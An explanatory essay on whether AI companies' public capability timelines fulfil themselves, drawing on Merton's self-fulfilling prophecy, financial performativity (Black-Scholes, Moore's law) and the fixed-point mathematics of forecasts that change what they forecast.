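# Self-fulfilling effects of AI developers' public timelines and capability forecasts

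## What AI developers predict in public, and how a prediction can affect its own outcome

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often state in public when they expect very capable systems to exist and what those systems will do. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the White House science office that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, 2025). In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, named September 2026 as the date for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. Rival companies, investors and governments may change their plans in response to such statements, and some of those changes could affect how soon the systems arrive. Sociologists have used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" since the 1940s for predictions that alter the events they describe, and have discussed the effect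 in banks, schools and race relations.

In this debate, a timeline is a stated expectation of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The level matters as much as the date, and the most familiar one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies use the term loosely. When asked on a livestream about AGI's arrival, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 goal instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

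Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and lists four properties. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It could use every interface available to a person working at a computer, including mouse, keyboard and web browser. It could work on complex tasks by itself for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Building such a system takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute requires chips, data centres and electricity, which someone has to order well in advance, so a predicted date several years away can affect spending now.

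### Forecasts, targets, planning assumptions and warnings

A sentence with a date in it can be any of four things:

- A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen. The test of a forecast is its accuracy.
- A target is a statement of what the speaker intends to bring about by a date. A company can set a target that it will probably miss.
- A planning assumption is a proposition that an organisation treats as true when it plans, whether or not its members believe it. A hospital that stocks up for a severe winter need not expect one.
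- A warning is a statement of what will or may happen unless somebody acts. The speaker often hopes that it will turn out false.

Developers' statements are seldom only one of these. Anthropic's submission to the White House, for example, varies in confidence even as a forecast. Anthropic wrote in one passage that powerful AI "could" emerge by a certain time, and in another that it "will be built during this Administration". In a public summary of the submission, the company wrote "we expect" and narrowed the window to late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to estimate the probability Anthropic had in mind. It found that some of the wording suggested more than 50% and some only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%, and settled on about 50% as a working guess.

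In the submission, Anthropic also projects that training a single leading model will require about five gigawatts of electric power by 2027, and asks the government to consider a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. Both treat rapid progress as a planning assumption, and the target is one Anthropic proposes for others to adopt. Anthropic also warns that its newest model has become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and asks for federal testing of future models. An official could accept the case for testing while doubting the date, but the projection, the target and the warning appear in the same document and rest on the same expectations about the near future.

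OpenAI has presented its dates sometimes as goals and sometimes as predictions. Altman wrote on the social network X that they were internal goals and that the company might totally fail to reach them, which treats them as targets. On the livestream he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have both systems on time, which is closer to a forecast, if a weak one (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). A reporter for The Information heard a "very specific prediction" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The following June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed the automated researcher among the company's goals and immediately afterwards stated an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. In September 2026, Altman treated the same statement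 as both a prediction and a goal when he told an audience of developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

None of this needs to involve bad faith. Someone who says "I'll be there by six" is both predicting and promising, and a company that controls part of an outcome can hardly forecast it without revealing something about its intentions. But the difference between a target and a forecast still matters. Targets are supposed to influence outcomes, and nobody faults a firm for working to meet one. It is stranger for a forecast to help bring about what it describes, because people rely on forecasts to learn what would happen anyway.

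### The audiences

The most immediate audience for a timeline is the company's own staff. Chen reported that Altman called OpenAI's two dates the "core thrust of our research program", so they presumably influence which projects get people and compute. Other developers also pay attention to timelines, and sometimes a company addresses them directly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced the research intern, OpenAI said it wanted to encourage a norm of public disclosure. It also argued that the law should require AI companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces more capable AI. A competitor may read the same post mainly as news about OpenAI's progress.

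Investors and suppliers want to know whether demand will justify what a developer spends. In the October 2025 post that gave the two dates, Altman also said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of compute, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years, and that it was comfortable with this given the growth it foresaw in capability and revenue. Governments may hear about timelines in formal submissions such as Anthropic's. Most of the public hears about them from the press, which can change the message. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected powerful AI to "reach consumers" as early as the following year. Anthropic had written only about when such systems would emerge, and a developer can have a system for some time before selling it.

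### Merton's bank

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) begins with a sentence by another sociologist, W. I. Thomas, which Merton called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People respond to what they think a situation means as well as to its objective features, and their behaviour has effects whether or not they understood the situation correctly.

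Merton's main illustration is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 with a large share of its resources in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors on the same day, so even a sound one depends on their belief that it will pay when asked. Anxious depositors line up to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others into joining it, and the bank soon fails. The rumour was false when it began but became true because enough people believed it. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no influence on the comet's orbit.

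He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He added that the prophet can afterwards cite events as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. Another of his examples is closer to the worries about AI. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

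In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. Such a prediction changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in price. So many farmers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses that the glut never comes. The economist looks mistaken, though the forecast may have been sound when it was published. An AI timeline would be self-defeating if it alarmed governments or developers enough that they slowed the work down.

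Merton's word "false" is hard to apply to AI forecasts. In March 2025 there was arguably no settled fact about whether powerful AI would exist by 2027, since that depended partly on decisions people had yet to make. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, covers such cases by referring to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", and asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The philosopher Matthew Kopec's account, as Harel describes it, is looser still. It requires only that publishing a prediction changes the probability of the event, even if this doesn't turn a false prediction into a true one.

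### Four conditions for self-fulfilment

For AI timelines, these ideas come down to four conditions:

1. People hear the prediction and take it seriously.
2. Some of them act on it.
3. Their acts make the predicted outcome likelier, or bring it about earlier.
4. Without the prediction, the outcome would not have happened, or would have happened later.

People can take a prediction seriously without good evidence for it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) lists other reasons they might do so: the forecaster has a reputation, others already rely on the prediction, the audience would like it to be true, or any prediction would help and this one is available. Several of these reasons apply to a leading AI company, which also knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't.

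A company might act on a prediction without believing it. It could doubt a rival's timeline and still hurry because it expects its investors to believe the rival. Harel would want someone in the chain to have at least some attitude towards the content of the prediction. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports there will be about scientific articles. Editors cover the prediction because the topic is fashionable, without any view on whether it is right, and their coverage brings the total up to the predicted number. Harel does not count this as self-fulfilment in the sense that interests him, since nobody reacted to what the scientist had predicted. The hurrying company passes his test more easily because it is reacting to the belief it expects investors to have in the rival's date.

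A prediction can affect its outcome in two ways, which King and Mertens distinguish using the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. The teacher may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or may simply mark the pupil's work more generously, so that the pupil "succeeds" without learning more. Predictions about AI are open to both effects when the milestone is vague and the company that named it also judges whether it has been reached. OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced its research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That doesn't show that OpenAI judged itself generously, but it does mean that for some milestones, whether a prediction counts as having come true depends partly on how the company judges its own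 results.

The hardest part of showing that a prediction fulfilled itself is establishing what would have happened without it. Suppose an investor buys more chips and cites a developer's timeline as the reason. The purchase may well bring powerful AI closer, but if the investor would have bought the same chips anyway because of the developer's sales, the timeline made no difference. From the outside, self-fulfilment looks like the ordinary case Biggs contrasts it with, in which a belief merely follows reality, as when a teacher expects much of a talented pupil and the pupil does well because of the talent.

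Researchers can sometimes test by experiment whether a prediction helped cause its own outcome. In a 1968 study that King and Mertens use as their main example, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of the children in a school at random and told their teachers that a test had shown these children would make unusual intellectual gains. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on AI timelines, because they can't randomly assign timelines to otherwise identical worlds. Biggs describes weaker methods for cases where experiments are impossible. Economic historians, for instance, check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks were enough to predict its failure, and suspect a self-fulfilling panic only if they were not.

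Biggs adds a requirement to the four conditions. He counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some participants misunderstand what is going on and take the outcome as proof that the belief was true from the start. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs does not count this because they know why they do it. By this stricter standard, a research team that meets its own published target has only carried out a plan. The standard would better fit a case in which an outsider takes the target date as a report on where the technology is heading, invests or gives political support for that reason, and later regards the result as confirmation. The looser sense, in which a prediction comes true at least partly because people believed it and acted on it, covers more of what critics of AI timelines have in mind.

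### Bringing a date forward

People who call AI timelines self-fulfilling usually mean that the forecasts make powerful AI arrive sooner. They can accept that it would eventually be built even if the companies had kept quiet, since there are plenty of other reasons to build it. This effect is more modest than the one in Merton's example, where a rumour destroyed a bank that would otherwise have lasted for many years.

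The accuracy of a developer's timeline does not show whether the timeline influenced the outcome. Suppose that without any public predictions a certain system would arrive in 2032. A developer forecasts 2028, the forecast attracts money and talent, and the system arrives in 2028. The forecast has fulfilled itself by changing the date, although the system would have arrived anyway. Now suppose that the same forecast moves the arrival only to 2030. It would be counted as a failure in a record of forecasting accuracy, but it still brought the system forward by two years, half as much as the successful forecast did.

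A difference of a year or two matters if safety research needs time to catch up with capability. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki accept that it may need that time. They want an international body that could, among other things, slow frontier development when safety work and society need time to keep pace. If published timelines shorten the time available, they matter largely regardless of whether they are correct.

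The debate over developers' timelines is therefore about whether public predictions influence rivals, investors and governments enough to change when the predicted capabilities arrive. If they do, it is also about whether anyone can still treat the predictions as neutral forecasts, or accept a company's defence that they are only planning assumptions.

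## Performativity, and how Moore's law became an industry schedule

Merton's bank failed because of a rumour, but a calculation can also change what it describes. Sociologists call this performativity and have studied it in the stock options market, where traders adopted a formula from economics and prices then moved closer to those it predicted. Something similar seems to have happened in the chip industry with Moore's law. Both cases resemble AI timelines more than a bank run does, because many of the people who relied on the predictions were well-informed professionals with money at stake.

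### From wedding vows to economic models

The idea goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who gave a BBC radio talk on "performative utterances" in 1956. Austin thought philosophers paid too much attention to whether statements were true or false, since people also use words to do things. Someone who says "I do" at their own wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. MacKenzie and Bamford point out in *Counterperformativity* that the circumstances have to be right. Both partners must be legally free to marry, for instance, and an authorised person must conduct the ceremony.

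In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, arguing that economics helps to make markets as well as describing them. This could mean several things, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie sorted them into grades (MacKenzie, 2006, *Is Economics Performative?*). Imagine a town where estate agents get a new formula for valuing houses:

- Performativity is generic if people use some part of economics, such as a theory, a model or a set of data, in economic practice. The agents look up the formula's value before setting an asking price, even if they would have asked the same anyway.
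- It is effective if the use makes a difference to economic processes. The agents ask for different prices because they have the formula.
- It is "Barnesian" if the use makes economic processes more like the theory's description of them. Houses start to sell for amounts closer to the formula's values.
- Counterperformativity is the opposite of the Barnesian kind, so the use makes economic processes less like the description. Banks trust the formula so much that they lend freely against its values, and the resulting boom carries prices far above them.

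"Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes. MacKenzie illustrates Barnes's idea with banknotes, which are money because people believe they are and treat them accordingly. Barnesian performativity is a special case of the effective kind, which is a special case of the generic kind. Evidence that people use a prediction therefore doesn't show that they are making it come true.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thinks that none of these grades counts as performativity in Austin's sense. In *Performativity* (2013), he accepts that economic theories have consequences, but says these come about through ordinary causes. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, whereas publishing a formula affects prices only if traders learn it, trust it and trade on it.

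His distinction also separates AI targets from AI forecasts. By announcing OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher, Altman made a public commitment, much like a promise. Building the researcher still requires budgets, chips and successful experiments, and anyone who says the announcement brought it closer needs evidence that the announcement contributed to each of these.

### The Black-Scholes formula

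An option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price on or before a certain date. People had traded options since at least the seventeenth century, using rules of thumb to price them. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula, which they had worked out with help from Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the bank. For an option to buy a share that pays no dividends, the price is:

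C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the current share price, K the price at which the owner may buy, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a riskless loan. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates over a year. The formula assumes that a trader can offset the option's gains and losses by constantly adjusting a holding of shares and cash. The option and this holding together carry no risk, so they should earn the riskless rate. Otherwise, traders could make money without risk until their buying and selling moved the price back.

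Future volatility is the only input to the formula that traders cannot look up. Suppose a share trades at $100, an option allows its owner to buy it for $100 in a year, and interest is zero. The formula gives a price of about $8 if volatility is 20%, and about $16 if it is 40%. Traders can also run the calculation backwards. If the option sells for $16, its "implied volatility" is about 40%. This provides a test of the formula, because options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, whatever the price at which they let the owner buy. A graph of implied volatility against that price should therefore be a flat line.

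The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in April 1973, and traders soon began using the formula. They couldn't use computers on the trading floor, so they carried paper. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, at $300 a month for 100 stocks in 1975, and traders often rolled them up tightly to show only the rows they needed. In a common strategy called "spreading", traders bought an option that looked cheap according to the formula and sold another on the same share that looked expensive. MacKenzie points out that this would tend to flatten the graph. Traders were profiting from the same discrepancies that economists would later measure to test the formula.

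The formula also put pressure on the prices of sellers who didn't believe in it. On the exchange's first day, Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm, found options selling for perhaps 30–40% more than the formula implied. He called Scholes in a panic and said the model was a joke. Scholes checked with Merton and replied that the model was right, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with. Sellers who thought the formula's prices were too low had to match competitors who trusted it, or lose the business. The firms that guaranteed traders' debts also used the formula to monitor risk, and a former lawyer for the exchange credited it with ending the suspicion that options were gambling.

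Prices did not fit the formula especially well at first. Black and Scholes tested it on a broker's records from 1966–1969 and found systematic mispricing. In a February 1976 newsletter, *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, Black wrote that an option's calculated value rarely matched its exchange price exactly. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the formula on a very large set of Chicago prices from August 1976 to August 1978. Among options that differed only in the price at which the owner could buy, he found typical deviations of around 2%. For options on stock indexes in the 1980s, the figure fell to about 1%.

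Part of the apparent improvement may come from a change in how the formula was tested. Rubinstein used whichever value of volatility made the formula fit best. Someone testing it with an independent estimate of volatility could find a large error simply because the estimate was poor.

The good fit ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. The probability of a fall as large as that day's in stock-index futures was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ on the formula's assumptions. When Rubinstein repeated his test on later prices, the flat line had disappeared. Options that would pay out in a crash now cost more, relative to other options, than the formula implied. This "skew" still existed when MacKenzie wrote about it almost two decades later.

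Option theory may even have made the crash worse. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, which applied the theory to set a floor under the value of their holdings. It required them to sell as prices fell, and the main official inquiry into the crash cited such sales as an important factor. MacKenzie thinks nobody can prove or rule out that these sales deepened the crash. If they did, this was counterperformativity, because using the theory helped cause the event that made it less accurate.

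The organisation that guarantees exchange-traded options in the United States later made use of this possibility. To decide how much money traders must deposit as security, it adopted a model that treats extreme price movements as fairly likely. Because the deposits already allow for such movements, the organisation doesn't suddenly demand much larger ones during a crisis, which could make the crisis worse. It hopes that using this model will help to make crashes rarer.

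### Other explanations for the fit

In an earlier history of the Chicago exchange, *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argued that markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate and that traders used it to exploit discrepancies, so its success did not come from discovering a pattern already in the prices. Mixon (2009) gives the formula a smaller role, arguing that it formalised and refined what option traders were already doing. He attributes the trading boom directly to the new exchanges, with the theory in "a key supporting role".

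Many of the changes that made the formula's assumptions more realistic had little to do with the formula. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions in May 1975, which made trading cheaper, and from 1982 investors could use futures to trade a whole stock index at low cost. These changes would probably have improved the formula's fit to market prices somewhat even if every trader had ignored Black's sheets.

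Another possibility is that the formula was correct and any mature market would have arrived at it. MacKenzie answers that prices have not returned to the formula since the 1987 crash, so it was never the only stable way to price options. This is a good reply but may not be decisive, because the crash also taught traders that markets can collapse in a day, and after that even a sound formula built on milder assumptions would stop fitting prices. MacKenzie cites research that finds the skew too large for this to explain all of it.

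The case for effective performativity is strong. In the 1970s the trading firm O'Connor and Associates coordinated its traders on exchanges in different cities by having them report implied volatilities, which nobody can calculate without an option-pricing model. MacKenzie calls the evidence for Barnesian performativity "only circumstantial". He also doubts that any formula could have become true just because respected economists proposed it. If a formula had badly mispriced options, traders who ignored it would have profited at the expense of those who followed it.

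### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, wrote an article for the magazine *Electronics*. He plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, found that it was doubling every year, and extended the line ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000 by 1975. Moore recalled in 1997 that he had only wanted to show that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap, and that precision hadn't mattered to the argument (Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*).

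The projection was quite accurate. In 1975 Moore revised it, predicting that the number would soon double only every two years, or grow by a factor of 32 over a decade. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that the revised rate was about right but the reasoning behind it was wrong. Moore expected growth to slow by around 1980 because a new kind of memory chip would use space so efficiently that clever circuit design would have little left to contribute. The new chips failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately.

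Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each revised to suit the industry of its time. That makes it harder to say that the law fulfilled itself. If people keep adjusting a prediction to match events, it will seem to come true whether or not it influences those events.

But the law clearly influenced chip makers. Moore said in the same interview that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and worked to do so. He joked that the law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Once Japanese companies saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew where the industry was going and became formidable competitors.

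No chip maker could keep pace with Moore's law alone, since each new generation also needed better materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily in the industry and set up national and international technology roadmaps. The US industry association published its first roadmap in the early 1990s, and an international one followed by the end of the decade. The roadmaps listed what each future generation of chips would require and when, including the width of the finest lines that equipment would have to print. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Competing equipment makers could therefore all see what their customers expected to need several years ahead.

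Moore's law was hardly a self-fulfilling prophecy by Biggs's stricter standard, because the engineers knew they were working to a schedule. The misunderstanding was among members of the public who thought of it as something like a law of nature. The looser definition fits better, though here too there is a rival explanation. Wally Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady progress to the learning curve that most manufacturing industries show, in which companies become more efficient as they gain experience of making a product (Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). The two explanations are compatible, because a learning curve describes how much an industry improves with each additional unit, while a shared schedule can affect how quickly it invests and expands production. Nobody can say how much slower progress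 would have been without the schedule.

Physical limits also constrained what expectations could achieve. Moore warned in 1997 that the industry might eventually "run out of gas" because materials are made of atoms. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company was taking about two and a half years to reach each new generation, rather than two. The generation Intel had planned for 2016 did not reach volume production until 2019. The company still had strong reasons to keep to the schedule, but it couldn't solve the manufacturing problems in time.

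An option's price is whatever people agree to pay, so if enough traders adopt a formula, prices will follow it. Belief in Moore's law, by contrast, could get companies to spend on research ($20–30 billion a year across the industry, by Moore's 1997 estimate), but the research still had to work for chips to improve. AI timelines resemble Moore's law in this respect.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

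The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a general version of this process in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will be able to do something. Once enough people in the field accept the promise, it goes onto the agenda and becomes a requirement. Those who work on the technology then have to deliver it or explain why they haven't, even if they never made the promise themselves. A chip company that doubted the roadmap still had to prepare for the next generation, because it would be in serious trouble if its competitors were ready and it wasn't.

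Borup and colleagues reviewed similar findings from other fields of technology in their 2006 paper *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They described expectations as "generative", meaning that expectations guide what people work on, make that work seem legitimate and attract investment. Expectations can have these effects even when they are accurate and everyone involved is honest.

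In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) takes a more critical view of promises about AGI, calling them "deep hype". Ordinary hype tends to build around a particular product or breakthrough and fade fairly quickly. Deep hype is built on promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite point in the future. Because these promises are hard to check in the present, investment can continue for much longer. On this account, uncertainty about what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money helps sustain the hype, as do venture capitalists, who encourage founders to overpromise.

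The paper is a theoretical analysis of selected statements by AI leaders and does not measure whether those statements changed what anyone invested. Its evidence that timelines keep shifting is also weaker than it looks. For example, it cites the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and his colleague Demis Hassabis, who in 2025 spoke of 2030, but these are forecasts by two different people that roughly agree despite being made fourteen years apart. Some of the promises, such as OpenAI's date for its research intern, are also specific enough to check.

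Vagueness helps explain how promises about AGI differ from Moore's law. A vague promise can attract many kinds of investor, and it survives disappointment more easily because its supporters can reinterpret it. But suppliers can't use "AGI by 2030" as a schedule, because it doesn't include numbers they can design to, as the chip roadmaps did. The parts of AI timelines that can serve as a schedule are the projections of chips and electric power. For example, a power company can plan around Anthropic's estimate of the electricity needed to train a single leading model without predicting when AI will reach a particular level of ability.

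### Which grade fits AI scaling trends

People who say that AI progress follows a trend often combine two different claims. One is about scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In the version that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, using ten times as much compute reduced a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%. This relationship doesn't predict when developers will use more compute, and investors' confidence cannot change it. The other claim is that the compute available to developers will keep growing at a certain rate. That growth depends on what people believe, because somebody has to pay for it.

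There is good evidence of generic performativity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasting models based on compute "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". They also say that investment carries real information about the future, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. These two points are in some tension, because if investors rely on the forecasts, their spending partly reflects those forecasts and can't fully count as independent support for them.

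Effective performativity is likely for spending. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 explicitly to fund AGI research, and investors would probably not have provided so much unless they expected AI to become far more capable. But they may have based that expectation on the developers' products and sales figures rather than on the public timelines.

Using these projections could also be counterperformative. If every developer orders chips based on the same projected growth, chips and electricity may become so scarce that each developer gets less compute than it planned for, and growth falls below the projection. Similarly, portfolio insurance may have failed because a technique that worked for one investor became dangerous when many tried to sell at once.

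The evidence does not establish Barnesian performativity, which would require AI to have moved closer to the forecasts because people used them. It is most plausible for compute. Companies project growth, order chips accordingly, and the growth then takes place, much as it did under the chip roadmaps, but rising sales could explain the same orders. The case is weaker for capabilities because researchers have no fixed prediction to measure against. MacKenzie could study options because traders used one standard formula for many years, and he warned that such research becomes very difficult where people use many different models and often replace them. AI forecasts also vary widely and change often. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI experts a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

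## The mathematics of forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can try to allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a developer privately expects powerful AI in 2034 but thinks that saying so would bring it forward to 2033. It could publish 2033 instead, but people would react to that date too, and AI might then arrive in late 2032. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this regress that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. Two papers from 1954 showed that he was too pessimistic, because under fairly mild conditions at least one forecast remains correct after everyone has reacted to it.

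### The 1954 results

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for a typical commodity. Producers base their supply partly on the price they expect, so a published price forecast affects supply and therefore the price. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the relationship as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the price that results and R describes the reaction. A correct public forecast is a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. This value is a fixed point of R, so a forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a fixed-point forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that one exists if R is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon proved a similar result in the same year for election polls, which can attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing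 one (an underdog effect).

A graph shows why this works. Its horizontal axis shows the dates a forecaster might announce, from 2027 to 2036, and its vertical axis shows the dates when AI would then arrive, over the same range. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The public's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge, the announced date is the earliest possible, so AI can't arrive before it and the curve must start on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the announced date is the latest possible, so the curve must end on or below the diagonal. If you can draw the curve without lifting your pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a correct forecast. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

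Boundedness keeps the curve inside the square. Vote shares are bounded because they can't be below 0% or above 100%, but dates have no natural upper limit. If AI always arrived a year after whatever date the forecaster announced, no announcement would be right. If a warning led governments to ban the technology permanently, there would be no arrival date to plot.

Continuity means that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. It fails if people act only when a forecast crosses some threshold. Suppose governments would halt the work if the announced date were before 2030, delaying AI until 2035, but would otherwise do nothing, and AI would arrive in 2029. Every possible announcement is then wrong, because the curve of outcomes against forecasts jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, without touching it.

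The cosmologist John Barrow thought this problem was fatal to Simon's argument. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete systems such as choices, and a voter has to choose one candidate or another. The economist Steven Durlauf had written in a review that Barrow was missing the point. The objection doesn't seem to matter much for elections in practice. If each voter who changes their mind moves the result by one vote in a million, the curve consists of tiny steps, and some forecast will be correct to within about one step. The objection is more serious for AI, where a few companies and governments make decisions that could each move the date by years.

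Correct forecasts can also fail to exist in less contrived cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that calculating P* requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of public prediction are those of private prediction, in which the forecaster keeps the forecast secret. That seems optimistic, since a forecaster could understand the technology perfectly and still misjudge how people will respond to the forecast.

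### A worked example with dates

Imagine that the public expects powerful AI in 2036, but that it would actually arrive in 2034 if nobody announced anything. Each year by which an announcement undercuts 2036 attracts enough money and talent to bring the arrival forward by 0.4 years. If a developer announces the date a, AI arrives at

T(a) = 2034 − 0.4(2036 − a).

If the developer announces 2028, it undercuts the public's expectation by eight years, so AI arrives 3.2 years sooner, at 2030.8. The announcement has had a large effect but is still wrong by 2.8 years. Announcing 2034, which would have been correct if the developer had kept it secret, is wrong too, because AI then arrives at 2033.2. To find the fixed point, set T(a) equal to a:

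a = 2034 − 0.4(2036 − a)

0.6a = 1219.6

a ≈ 2032.7.

The correct forecast still has an effect, since announcing 2032.7 brings AI forward by about 1.3 years.

Now suppose that early dates alarm people, so that each year the announced date falls before 2036 delays AI by 0.4 years instead. The formula becomes T(a) = 2034 + 0.4(2036 − a). Announcing 2028 now gives 2037.2, more than nine years after the forecast date and 3.2 years later than if the developer had said nothing. This is a self-defeating prophecy, but a developer could still announce a correct date, about 2034.6, which would cause only a small delay.

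If we could rerun history, a forecaster who didn't know how strong the reaction was could approach the fixed point by trial and error. The developer in the original example could announce 2034, see AI arrive at 2033.2, announce 2033.2 in the next run, and then announce about 2032.9 and 2032.8 in the two after that. Each correction removes 60% of the remaining error. Roger Buck, the philosopher who used the example of the wheat glut, thought the 1954 theorem described a series of corrections like this. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood the theorem, though they called the mistake tempting.

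When people react strongly to forecasts, trial and error can lead a developer away from the correct one. Suppose that AI would arrive in 2034 if the developer forecast 2036, and that each year the forecast is moved earlier delays AI by 1.5 years, while each year it is moved later speeds AI up by the same amount. The correct forecast is then 2035.2. But if the developer forecasts 2034, AI arrives in 2037. If it corrects its forecast to 2037, the arrival date moves to 2032.5, and correcting to 2032.5 moves it to 2039.25. Each correction overshoots 2035.2 by more than the last.

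### Two correct forecasts

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast but doesn't rule out others. Suppose investors will release a large fund only if they believe that powerful AI will arrive in 2029, and that with this money it does arrive in 2029. If they expect any later date, they keep the money and AI arrives in 2035. If investors believe a developer's forecasts, the developer can correctly announce either 2029 or 2035. If it announces 2032, it will be wrong by three years. The curve meets the diagonal twice despite having a jump, because continuity is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary.

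If investors released the money gradually as the expected date got earlier, the curve would be S-shaped and would cross the diagonal a third time, somewhere between 2029 and 2035. A forecast of that exact date would also be correct. But a slightly earlier forecast would attract enough extra money to make AI arrive even earlier than announced, and a slightly later one would reduce funding enough to make it arrive even later than announced.

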